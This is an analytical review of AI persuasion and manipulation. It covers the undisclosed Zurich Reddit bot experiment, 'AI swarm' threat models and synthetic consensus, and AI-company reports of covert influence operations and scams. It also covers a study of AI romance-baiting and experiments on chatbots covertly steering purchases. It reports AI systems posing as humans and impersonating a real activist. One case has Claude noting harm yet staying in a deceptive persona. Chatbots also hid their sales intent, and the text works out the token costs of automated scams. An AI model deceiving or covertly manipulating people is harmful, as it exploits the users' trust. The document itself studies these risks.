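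The study also tested little conversation. The archive's 1,532 comments are spread over 1,515 threads, so the bots almost never commented twice in the same thread. The results are closer to those for single written messages than to those for long chats. But the bots did persuade some people outside a paid survey. They also avoided the low reply rates that limit campaign texting by answering people who had already asked for arguments, though an operator can only do this where such people gather.

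The draft says users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments, and suggests that AI botnets could therefore blend into online communities. But a company spokesperson told Research Live (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*) that Reddit had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward, and only 13 were still active when the moderators published their list. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, nevertheless said the company hadn't known about the experiment. Both statements can be true, because a platform can remove fake accounts one at a time without realising that they have the same operator.

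### Disclosure and withdrawal

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university and waited for its answer before informing the forum on 26 April. The chair of the faculty's ethics commission replied that the principal investigator had received a formal warning, but that the commission couldn't block publication. The university added that the project had produced important insights at minimal risk, and that suppressing them would therefore be disproportionate.

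Its position soon changed. Lee called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The researchers, who have remained anonymous, then apologised, decided not to publish and stopped using the data. Outsiders can't redo the main comparison, because the archive doesn't show which version of the AI wrote which comment.

Research Live reports that in April 2024 the ethics committee reviewed a project on using AI to reduce polarisation and called the study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and obey the platform's rules, but this advice wasn't binding. According to the CMV Mod Team, the committee had authorised arguments based on values, but the researchers later switched to personalised ones without consulting it again.

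### Objections and the researchers' defence

The researchers argued that the setting was ethical because people on the forum ask for arguments against their views. They said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked each comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules.

Critics answered most of this. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen" on Bluesky, as Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst responds to the claim of minimal risk by saying that people in a study are providing a service, so researchers have to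 inform them even of low risks. The moderators said they would have refused permission, and pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum without deceiving anyone on it.

That last comparison is a little unfair, since an offline test can't show how people respond to a comment they believe a human wrote. But the researchers had an alternative to experimenting on people without their knowledge. The later universal basic income experiment kept its aim secret from participants who knew they had joined a study.

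Other objections concern people who never read the comments. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), the Coalition for Independent Technology Research says the researchers also wronged the marginalised groups whose members the AI impersonated. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that the forum wasn't full of bots, and whether it could serve its purpose without that trust.

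The researchers' best argument is that users had invited disagreement, but that invitation didn't cover made-up testimony. A comment like "I work at a shelter and I've seen this" offers the speaker's experience as evidence. Here the experience was invented, so the comment was manipulation by deception, even if its general points were all sound.

### What counts as a swarm

The Zurich accounts hardly ever appeared in the same thread, so they didn't back each other up. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, are worried about accounts that do. Their article, which appeared in *Science* in January 2026 and has 22 authors, defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five features:

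1. They have lasting identities and memories.
2. They work towards shared goals while varying what they say and how they say it.
3. They adjust in real time to engagement, to signals from the platform and to people's responses.
4. They need very little human oversight.
5. They can operate on several platforms.

Variation among its accounts would make a swarm harder to catch than an older botnet. Detectors generally look for accounts that behave too similarly to be a coincidence, such as those that post the same text at the same hours. A swarm's accounts could post at different hours and use different slang, and one might post about football for months before it mentioned an election.

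The article describes many possible harms, including mass harassment of journalists and politicians, and fake websites meant to end up in the training data of future AI models. Its most distinctive claim is about *synthetic consensus*, the false appearance that many independent people agree. Unlike harassment and fake websites, synthetic consensus works only if readers believe the accounts belong to separate people.

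### Ten endorsements from one operator

Someone chatting with a single AI system has to judge its arguments, while someone reading a forum can also count how many people agree. Counting is reasonable when the comments come from different people, but not when one operator has written them all, because strangers with different experiences and sources are less likely to agree on something false than on something true.

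Suppose a woman wants to know whether a planned bypass would reduce traffic in her town, and thinks the chances are even. She assumes that a typical resident would endorse the claim 60% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false. Each independent endorsement then multiplies the odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. She finds ten on a local forum:

1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 to 1, or a probability of about 98%

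If a construction company wrote all ten, and would have written them whether or not the claim was true, they are not evidence either way and she should stay at 50%. If one sincere resident wrote them using ten accounts, they count as one endorsement and she should be at 60%.

She can't tell which of these has happened, and even a slight suspicion makes a surprising difference. Say she allows a 1% chance that the company wrote the whole thread. The probability of seeing ten endorsements is then:

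- if the claim is true: 99% × 0.6¹⁰ + 1% ≈ 1.60%
- if the claim is false: 99% × 0.4¹⁰ + 1% ≈ 1.01%

The odds are now about 1.6 to 1, a probability of 61%. They fall so far because ten honest residents would all agree just 0.6% of the time even if the claim were true, whereas the company can produce a unanimous thread every time. A careful operator would therefore add a sceptic or two. The 98% is too high in any case, because residents who read the same local paper aren't fully independent.

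By the same calculation, a reader this cautious would discount ten real neighbours almost as heavily, which harms honest people. Schroeder and colleagues expect trust to fall similarly as people realise how much online speech may come from AI. They add that some operators may welcome being caught, because exposure also spreads doubt.

Synthetic consensus is hard to detect by reading comments one at a time. All ten endorsements could be polite and accurate, with none of the eight cues for manipulation, because the only deception is about how many people wrote them.

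It also changes the influence formula. People can be influenced without replying to the bots, so the share who read the thread replaces the share who converse. That share could be far higher than the share who answer a campaign's bot, though glancing at ten short comments presumably influences a person much less than a long chat does.

### Experiments with AI majorities

Several small experiments have tested whether people respond to the number of AI voices. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024), 94 people discussed two social issues with one, three or five AI agents. The content was the same however many agents presented it. People who faced several agents felt more pressure to agree and moved further towards the agents' position. When the agents already agreed with them, these people's views became more extreme. Five agents worked no better than three, and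 more people in the five-agent group rejected the arguments and moved the other way. Each group had only about 30 people, so the comparison between three and five agents is rough.

This result is odd if people treat agreement only as evidence. Song and colleagues point out that anyone can set up several agents on the same data, so the number of agents has nothing to do with whether they are right. Participants' comments suggest that many wanted to fit in with the group, even though it consisted of software.

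Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, put 127 people in group chats with three GPT-4o agents. In one condition, all three agents opposed the person from the start. In another, one opposed and two agreed. The third began the same way, but the two supporters then changed sides one after the other. On factual statements, united opposition changed opinions fastest and most. On questions of value, such as policy preferences, the differences were smaller and less consistent. A swarm might therefore be better at convincing people of a factual claim about a policy than at changing what they want from it.

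Two features of the design weaken the result. Three opponents supply more counterarguments than one, so the number of arguments varied along with the number of voices. And the clearest differences are in absolute change, which counts movement away from the agents as well as towards them. When Lee and Lee took direction into account, the gap between the united opposition and the gradual switch narrowly missed statistical significance.

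Participants' explanations are at least as informative as the averages. When the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, people often suspected coordination and resisted changing their minds. Some dismissed the agents that agreed with them as "yes-men" and trusted the lone dissenter more. The gradual switch made some people more confident, as if evidence were building up, but others found the unexplained changes of mind suspicious. An operator would therefore have to make its personas differ convincingly, as the second feature in the swarm definition requires.

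A third experiment tested how many agents it takes to change a group's habits. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), players described the same abstract shape over 40 rounds with randomly chosen partners, some of them AI. When an eighth of the players were AI, the agents mostly adapted to the humans, and the group agreed more than an all-human group did. When a third or a half were AI, agreement broke down. When three quarters were AI, the group agreed strongly again but used the agents' words, with "triangle" and "square" replacing "rabbit" and "sit".

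The researchers also told agents that made up a third of a group to stick to their own wording. Those agents had more influence over the ideas in the final descriptions, but the group agreed less. This suggests that an inflexible minority of bots may disrupt a consensus more easily than create one. However, the task was to describe a shape rather than discuss politics, and the agents weren't trying to persuade anyone.

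All three experiments took place in small, artificial groups. Both Song and colleagues and Lee and Lee studied groups of AI agents, not AI posing as members of the public. Hiding the AI might well strengthen the effect, since players in the description game were at first reluctant to adopt wording from partners they took for AI. But people on a real forum can leave, and they also see replies from humans who disagree.

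### Forecast and evidence

The obvious objection to the swarm warning is that nobody has clearly observed such a swarm. Schroeder and colleagues are fairly open about this, calling the routes from swarms to political harm "conditional claims" and saying they separate documented trends from projections. The trends they document include deepfakes in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. They also cite the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites, apparently so that AI models will absorb them. Neither the deepfakes nor the network is a swarm by their own definition.

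The Zurich accounts don't meet it either. They posted under lasting usernames, but a researcher reviewed every comment, each post got a separately written reply, and the accounts didn't work together to create an impression of agreement.

The history of covert operations gives more reason for doubt. Schroeder and colleagues cite the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign on Twitter, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that human-run operations are expensive and slow to adapt, and that AI can remove those limits. AI can do that for the writing, but if nearly all the posts reach the same few people, producing more posts won't necessarily bring in new readers. Most of the covert networks that AI companies have exposed so far have also struggled to find readers.

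A swarm could get around this by joining communities that already have readers, as the Zurich bots did for four months. The bots collected more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation, but lost most of their accounts. Such losses matter more for a swarm than they did for the experiment, because a reply can earn a delta within a day, while an account has to survive for months or years to become a trusted regular.

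Supporters of the warning can reply, with some justification, that the lack of known cases proves little because a successful swarm would go unnoticed. But they could say the same however many years passed without a case. A more useful test would be whether investigators ever find long-standing accounts with separate histories and a single operator, and can show that these accounts changed what a community believed. Schroeder and colleagues cite no such case.

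## Covert influence networks and scams found by AI companies

An AI company may be able to watch an operator plan a covert campaign if the operator uses its model to write the posts, whereas a social network can notice a fake account only after it starts posting. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations among the accounts Anthropic removed between December 2025 and August 2026. The operators ranged from government bodies and commercial firms to one person in a rural district of Bangladesh, and nearly all used Claude to produce material for publication. Fraudsters rely much more on conversation, because many need weeks of private chat to win a victim's trust.

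### Political influence for hire

One commercial network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on roughly 70 fake news sites. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the articles. Claude wrote some of the articles from scratch and adapted others from real journalism, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for readers with opposing politics. The bylines named journalists who didn't exist.

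Anthropic traced the network to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency, and concluded that the network's political slant depended on who was paying. Anthropic couldn't identify the customers, but 318 of the articles were about the Democratic Republic of Congo and typically supported the Congolese government on mineral deals and tensions with Rwanda, so one customer may have had a stake in that conflict. Anthropic found no evidence that a government directed the work.

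A second commercial operation focused on Malaysia. Its operator used Claude to build software that managed about a thousand fake X accounts. The software used census data and millions of voter records to target each of the country's 222 parliamentary constituencies with messages about race, religion and royalty. The operation ran a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse and produced dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups. One request was for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account.

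Anthropic says that BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company, sold access to this platform. The company denies this. Malaysiakini's *Istanbul tech firm rejects claims it abused Claude AI* (2026) quotes its statement that it had no "involvement, knowledge, or approval", and reports that it was checking whether people previously associated with it had used its name. Both accounts could be partly true. A provider can read what an account holder types but may not be able to tell whether that person represents the company named in the documents.

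The Star's *MCMC seeks details from Anthropic over alleged AI use in political manipulation* (2026) reports that the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission asked Anthropic for more information about the alleged manipulation. *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response* (Morden, 2026) reports that the commission was still waiting for an answer five days later. The commission is in an awkward position because Anthropic says the operator had pursued a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, though Anthropic found no evidence that the operator got one.

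In 2025, Anthropic had already described a similar business that ran more than a hundred bot accounts for paying clients. A politician who hires such a firm can deny involvement and doesn't have to build a network, but has to rely on the seller's own figures. In the Malaysian case, the operator's dashboard recorded millions of likes or views for one senior official's account, and Anthropic couldn't verify them. A view from a fake account persuades nobody, although it may make a post look popular or push it higher in real people's feeds. The seller can deliver high numbers even if no voter reads the posts.

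### The cloned activist

Only one of the nine operations is known to have used Claude to hold live conversations. Its operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real Iranian activist, copy his style and chat about politics with his contacts as if it were him. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realize they weren't talking to him. The operation also sent an invented news headline to more than 30 of them at once.

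Anthropic linked the operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition group in exile, and found that at least four of the people involved worked for the group's political front, in its media. Anthropic couldn't verify how much control the group's leadership had over the operation.

The operators also analysed 51,944 archived messages from these chats to write psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran. Separately, they searched more than 500 social media channels and sorted people by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. Talking politics can be dangerous in Iran, so the people profiled could be harmed even if the conversations never changed their minds.

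The number of people reached was tiny compared with a campaign's texting list. But each conversation may have had an unusually strong effect, because the AI had the voice and history of somebody the contacts already trusted, whereas in the survey experiments it was a stranger. Nobody measured whether the conversations persuaded the contacts.

The surveillance part of Anthropic's report describes another case that involved conversation, with a person directing it. An operator who worked in Chinese and knew no Arabic was trying to recruit informants with access to Uyghur fighters in Syria. Claude drafted the messages in the local dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security. AI removed a language barrier here, which would help an operator even without making them more persuasive.

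The other influence operations mostly published material rather than holding conversations. So did a group of accounts, likely from China, that OpenAI banned for generating comments and images blaming AI data centres for rising electricity prices. Such material might create a false appearance of agreement, but unlike the chatbots in the persuasion experiments, it couldn't answer a reader's objection unless somebody wrote a reply.

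### How far the material spread

Both companies rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which the investigator Ben Nimmo devised in 2020. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* defines its six categories by where the material travels:

1. It stays in one community on one platform.
2. It spreads to several platforms within one community, or to several communities on one platform.
3. It spreads across several platforms and reaches several communities.
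4. Mainstream media pick it up.
5. Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

Investigators can apply the scale quickly because it uses only what they can observe in public. As Brookings explains, they don't have to measure whether the people targeted changed their behaviour. The ratings therefore describe how material spreads, and a high rating doesn't mean that anyone changed their mind.

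| Operation | What the operators used Claude for | Audience Anthropic found | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person in Kenya | Batches of 50 tweets | No real people | 1 |
| French commercial network | Articles for about 70 fake news sites | Little observable engagement | 2 |
| Malaysian platform | Fake-account software, rewritten news, dossiers | No spread to genuine communities | 2 |
| Iranian opposition group | Chats as a real activist, posts, videos | Engagement unconfirmed | 2 |
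| One person in Bangladesh | Invented news for livestreams | None beyond the accounts carrying it | 3 |
| Iranian state institutions | Campaign plans, personas, posts | Channels sympathetic to the Revolutionary Guards | 3 |
| Operation directed from the UAE | Posts by about 300 fake influencers, testimony for the UN | Broad attention unconfirmed | 3 |
| Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic | Radio scripts and articles | Daily FM radio, local news sites | 4 |
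| Russian state media staff | Articles and broadcast captions | From about 2,000 views of one post to a live broadcast | Not given |

Anthropic found that most of the material drew little or no authentic engagement. The largest genuine audiences came through state media, which already had radio and television stations. In the Central African Republic, for example, Claude reduced the work of producing the operator's propaganda, but the audience came from a station that people could tune in to every day.

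OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that some AI-written posts from a Russia-linked operation got tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch got almost none. Because the same process had produced all of them, OpenAI concluded that the popularity of the accounts that posted them mattered more than the use of AI.

The ratings are sometimes hard to interpret. OpenAI put a campaign about the arrest of an alleged cult leader in Argentina in Category 4 because regional news sites had carried some of its articles, but the campaign's Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions. Anthropic gave the Bangladeshi operation a 3 because matching videos appeared on several platforms. The scale's definition of a 3 requires the material to reach several communities, and Anthropic found no evidence of a wider audience.

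Private conversation is a bigger problem for the scale. The cloned activist case involved intimate political chats with people at risk, but it received a 2, the same score as the French news sites, whose articles hardly anyone read. A fraudster who took a victim's life savings over WhatsApp would rank at the bottom. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that need to go viral, and proposes a framework that also covers individual conversations with AI and gradual entry into communities. It quotes Anthropic's 2025 call for measures of "relationship building and community integration".

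The finding that few people engaged is also uncertain, because the companies can count only the operations they catch, and Anthropic chose its cases for being notable or new. Anthropic also stopped several operations before they could build an audience, so low engagement may reflect early detection. Early detection is a weaker explanation for the French network. Its sites were publishing in September 2025, and the earliest removals in Anthropic's report date from December, so it probably had at least two or three months to find readers.

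### What a provider can see

A provider can see planning and drafting that readers never see. The Bangladeshi operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake", and staff of Iranian institutions hid their location but named their employers in the chats. These admissions can reveal an operator's intentions far better than a finished article does. They also let a provider connect material that looks unrelated, such as 70 newspapers with the same author.

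Anthropic says it can't observe an operation directly once the material is published, and then has to rely on public posts, journalists and other companies. It may never learn who paid, how many real people read the material or what other AI models the operator used. Several investigations began with evidence from outsiders. The group All Eyes on Wagner tipped off Anthropic about the Central African operation, OpenAI warned Anthropic about the Kenyan one, and WhatsApp gave OpenAI the lead on a scam network in Cambodia.

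Refusing a request doesn't necessarily stop an operation. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. These described a much larger programme with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own machines. AI companies can't monitor those models, so their own reports will tend to overrepresent operators who depend on commercial services.

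Fraud is even harder for an AI company to judge. If a victim pays by bank transfer, the company's records may not show the payment. OpenAI's estimates of victims and income come mainly from what the scammers typed, and a scammer may exaggerate to impress a boss.

### Dating scams and fake dating apps

OpenAI divides most scams into three stages. The scammer makes contact (the "ping"), stirs up an emotion such as attraction or fear (the "zing"), and then takes the money (the "sting"). In an operation OpenAI named Date Bait, which very likely ran from Cambodia, AI handled much of the first stage and helped the human scammers with the other two.

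The scammers bought social media ads for a fake dating and escort service and aimed them at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The ads linked to a chat with an AI "receptionist" that flirted, asked what sort of woman and relationship the man wanted, and sent him to the messaging app Telegram. There, human workers using ChatGPT and automated replies continued the conversation and invited him to join a dating platform. A "mentor" then pressed him to complete a series of increasingly expensive tasks, such as buying a VIP card or leaving a hotel deposit. The scammers called the final payment "the kill" and blocked the victim once he had sent as much as he could.

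Campaign texting is limited because few voters expect a conversation when a candidate texts them. The advertisements solved this problem, since anyone who clicked had already shown an interest and expected one.

OpenAI estimated that Date Bait was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month, and the scammers' messages suggested they were making thousands of dollars a day. If "hundreds" means 200 to 900 and "thousands" means 2,000 to 9,000, the average victim lost about $70 to $1,350 a month. OpenAI also reproduces a demand for 20.5 million rupiah, which it converts to $12,000. At roughly 17,000 rupiah to the dollar, it comes to about $1,200, which fits the other figures much better.

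In July, OpenAI described another Cambodian network in *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). OpenAI reports that the network's workers ran romance, investment, gambling and police-impersonation scams side by side, and often combined them. A worker might build trust through a dating persona and then recommend cryptocurrency or gold trading. The network ran a wider range of scams than Date Bait, but OpenAI gives no evidence that it had more victims. OpenAI says the network may have dealt with hundreds of targets, some of whom reportedly lost thousands of dollars each.

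Its messages were clearly manipulative: they cited guaranteed returns, bonuses about to expire, and fines for crimes the victim hadn't committed. They also told people to keep the conversation secret, which helps a scammer because a friend or relative could easily expose the scam. Politicians have less of this protection because their opponents can publicly attack their claims.

Some scammers go back to people who have already lost money. In a third Cambodian operation, workers used ChatGPT to pose as lawyers and American officials who could recover stolen funds for a fee. The FBI warned that this scam targeted vulnerable people, particularly the elderly.

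The largest AI-run conversations in these reports took place on fake dating apps. Anthropic found that a China-based studio had built more than 20 of them and advertised them as fully human. During two weeks in April 2026, over 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people, and Claude produced about 2.36 million messages:

2,360,000 ÷ 25,000 ≈ 94 messages per person, or nearly seven a day

Vector Political, the campaign texting firm, had to send 2.5 million texts over about half a year to have roughly as many conversations as the dating apps did. The apps didn't depend on replies to cold messages because their users had installed them to talk to strangers.

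The studio put roughly three AI personas in the feed for every real person. The real people were paid workers who made video calls and followed users on social media, which helped convince users that the app was genuine. Another AI model suggested replies for the workers, so their chats were partly automated too.

Unlike Date Bait, these apps made money by charging users for messages and matches beyond a set limit, so the studio earned more the longer users stayed hopeful. Some users told the personas about serious illness or acute distress. In a few sampled chats, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning but replied in character.

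### How scam compounds organise their workers

The companies see mostly what scammers type into their models. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed five victims and 145 insiders who had worked in the scam compounds, between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of human trafficking, and 30 held higher positions, such as team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

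The researchers studied romance-baiting, in which a scammer builds a romantic or friendly relationship and then introduces a fraudulent investment. They call its stages the Hook, the Line and the Sinker. In the Hook, workers message large numbers of strangers and collect basic facts about those who answer. In the Line, they chat daily for weeks or months, following a script and using an invented life story. Senior staff take over for the Sinker. They show the victim small fake profits, may let the victim withdraw some real money, and then press for a much larger investment.

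The researchers mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar and found that 87% of them, about 260 people, worked on the first two stages, where the job was mostly text conversation. The other 40 or so handled the final theft, management, money laundering and technology. The 87% figure comes from this division alone, although the paper's summary applies it to scam labour in general. Other compounds may divide the work differently.

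All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day to polish messages, translate them and draft replies from the chat history. A few scam compounds were testing whether one worker could handle more victims with its help, but nobody reported that AI ran the whole trust-building stage. Insiders said this was because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model.

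OpenAI found signs of the same labour system in the July network. Its users kept records of workers' debts, wage deductions and fines, and some of their conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts, so the person sending the loving messages may be a prisoner. Automation could reduce the demand for forced labour, but it could also let the syndicates run more scams from places the police can't easily find.

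### AI and human partners over seven days

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI could do the work of the Line. They recruited volunteers, mainly from a university community, for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day each over seven days. One partner was a person and the other was an AI built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the volunteers thought both were human. Both partners followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks, though the researchers kept the conversations platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

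Of the 32 people who enrolled in the main study, 22 finished.

| | AI partner | Human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Installed the app | 46% (10 people) | 18% (4 people) |
| Share of volunteers' messages | 70–80% | 20–30% |

The volunteers also trusted the AI more on the study's combined scale, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.007). One described it as "a very good listener". In the political experiments, AI seemed to persuade people with large numbers of factual claims, but here it apparently worked by being attentive and always available. An operator could use either approach, depending on what it wants from the person.

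The result for the app is much weaker than it looks from the percentages, because only six more people obeyed the AI (10) than the human (4). Every volunteer had both partners, so the right test compares how many obeyed only the AI with how many obeyed only the human. The difference passes the usual 5% threshold only if all four who obeyed the human also obeyed the AI. If even one of them obeyed only the human, the split becomes seven to one, and a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

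The comparison wasn't quite equal either. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, with different explanations, and some volunteers may have found one app more useful. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training who chatted as part of their jobs. A scammer with months of practice, working under threat, might do considerably better.

The study leaves out the stages before and after the Line. The researchers told people to chat every day, so the results don't measure how many strangers would answer an AI's first message or still be talking to it a week later. Installing a free app is also a much smaller favour than sending savings to a trading site. The experiment is reasonable evidence that an AI can keep up a friendship by text for a week without most people realising what it is, but it gives little indication of how much money the AI could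 obtain.

A few volunteers became suspicious, usually because their partner knew so much, but nearly all accepted its excuses. After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified it, which the researchers attributed to hindsight. One volunteer wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real".

Automatic filters did no better at spotting the deception. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long romance-baiting chats and ran them through three common moderation tools, none of which identified a single scam. One of the tools, Llama Guard 3, caught 97.6% of tax scams, which open with threats and demands. The romance chats contained only the Hook and the Line, so they were friendly throughout. A filter that checks one message at a time can't detect manipulation in "how did your interview go?", because the manipulation lies in the sender's hidden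 aim.

### Why fraud pays when few people reply

The same number of texts and replies can produce very different results for an election campaign and a fraudster. A campaign gets at most one vote from each person, needs thousands of votes to change most elections, and gains nothing from losing by a smaller margin. A fraudster keeps the money from each victim no matter how many other people ignore the message, and one victim can bring in hundreds of times as much as another.

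The fraudster's break-even point for outreach is:

**share of people contacted who must pay = cost per contact ÷ average loss**

Gressel and colleagues report that victims of romance-baiting often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. If each text costs one cent and each victim loses $10,000, a fairly low figure, the scammer recovers the cost of the texts when one recipient in a million falls for the scam. For a scam like Date Bait, with an average loss of perhaps $300, the break-even share is one in 30,000.

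Suppose a fraudster spends $25,000 to send 2.5 million texts, the same number Vector Political sent. Three victims who lose $10,000 each would more than cover the cost. Thirty would bring in $300,000, leaving $275,000 for staff, fake websites and money laundering. A political campaign that gained only thirty votes from the same number of texts would have failed, and even the 1,250 votes it might win on optimistic assumptions would rarely decide a race.

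Fraudsters also don't need to persuade a typical person. The workers in the compounds ask early about a target's job, family and investments, and drop people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts. A campaign can choose its targets too, but it can't win by persuading only the loneliest or most trusting one in ten thousand. The average effects in survey experiments are a poor guide to fraud, because an AI that persuaded almost no one could still be very profitable if it worked on a handful of people with savings.

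The compounds drop so many people because weeks of a worker's attention are expensive. AI could change that. Suppose a model sends a target 40 replies a day for a month, and for each one it reads 3,000 tokens of instructions and recent messages and writes 50:

- tokens read: 30 × 40 × 3,000 = 3.6 million
- tokens written: 30 × 40 × 50 = 60,000

The month of daily conversation costs about 39 cents with Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest current model, at $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written. It costs about $31 with Claude Fable 5.2, the company's top general model. The insiders who said trafficked workers were cheaper spoke in 2024 and 2025, so their comparison may no longer hold. If it doesn't, syndicates will have less reason to drop people with modest savings, and could find it profitable to spend a month talking to someone with only a few hundred dollars to lose.

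## Chatbots that sell and chatbots that keep people talking

Legitimate businesses also make money from conversations that their customers usually start. People open a shop's assistant to buy something, and a companion app for the company of a chatbot friend or partner. The operator's interests can still differ from the customer's, because the shop would rather sell some products than others and the app earns more if people stay longer.

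### An experiment with sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how much a chatbot can influence what people buy. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. Software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so on average they were no better or worse than the rest.

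Some participants used an ordinary search page, which put two sponsored books at the top of every ten results. Each of the others talked to one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each time the model searched the catalogue, it got back five books, one of them sponsored.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
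| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first and neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning in advance and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The neutral chatbot did no better than the search page, allowing for chance, so conversation alone gave the seller little. The instruction to persuade added 34.4 points. If it put nobody off a sponsored book, it won over nearly half of the people who would otherwise have chosen something else:

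34.4 ÷ (100 − 26.8) ≈ 47%

The results were similar for all five models.

Warning people in advance barely helped, and more than half of them still chose a sponsored book. That share was 5.7 points lower than without the warning, a difference that isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. But the margin of error runs from a fall of 12.5 points to a rise of 1, so the warning may have had a moderate effect that the experiment didn't detect. The researchers also recruited the warned group two weeks after they had finished with the unwarned one. In the political experiment described earlier, warning people about a chatbot's bias reduced persuasion by 28%. Here the warning removed about 17% of the persuading chatbot's lead over the neutral one, so the two results may be similar.

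The effect was large partly because the stakes were low. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead, and only 30–39% kept the book. In a pilot that offered two dollars, almost everyone took the money. Most participants evidently cared little which book they got, and someone spending $900 on a laptop would have more reason to check the chatbot's advice.

### How the models steered people

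Salvi and colleagues compared how the models described sponsored and unsponsored books within the same conversation. Superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common for the sponsored books, and appeals to the reader's tastes were 65 points more common. The unsponsored books got caveats or warnings 55 points more often and perfunctory descriptions 42 points more often. Outright false claims were rare.

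A model's criticism of the alternatives was a better predictor of a customer choosing the sponsored book than its praise for that book. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their tactics in response to each customer. But it suggests that fact-checking would miss much of the steering, since a warning that a rival novel starts slowly may be true. The bias comes from giving such warnings mainly about books without a sponsor.

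Models told to hide their intent largely stopped giving the other books flat descriptions and made about half as many extra appeals to personal taste for the sponsored ones. These changes made their persuasion harder to notice but much less effective. When sponsored books were labeled, the models sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

Shoppers may be able to counter sponsored recommendations by asking for a table. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) revisits an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 models, after a soft nudge from the operator, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much. It reports that a thirty-token request for a table defeated the sponsored recommendations in twelve models. A table gives every option the same columns, which makes it harder to describe one flight more fully and favourably than another. But shoppers who trust the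 assistant have no particular reason to ask for one.

### Whether buyers noticed or minded

Only 22.3% of the people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, though four in five of those could say which books it had favoured. With the hidden version, 14.6% reported bias. The published figures imply that 10–12% reported bias in the two groups where nobody tried to persuade them, so the hidden version raised suspicion only slightly.

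Accuracy was only 35.1% even among people who saw labels throughout. Salvi and colleagues suspect that these participants noticed the labels but didn't connect them with the way the chatbot talked. Some may also have thought that openly labelled promotion didn't count as bias, in which case the score would understate their understanding.

People who had faced persuasion were about as likely as the others to keep their book rather than take the dollar. The researchers conclude that the chatbots created genuine conviction. But the sponsored books were a random selection, so persuaded readers may have kept theirs because they were about as good as the ones they would have picked anyway. A real shop has more reason to promote whatever has the highest profit margin.

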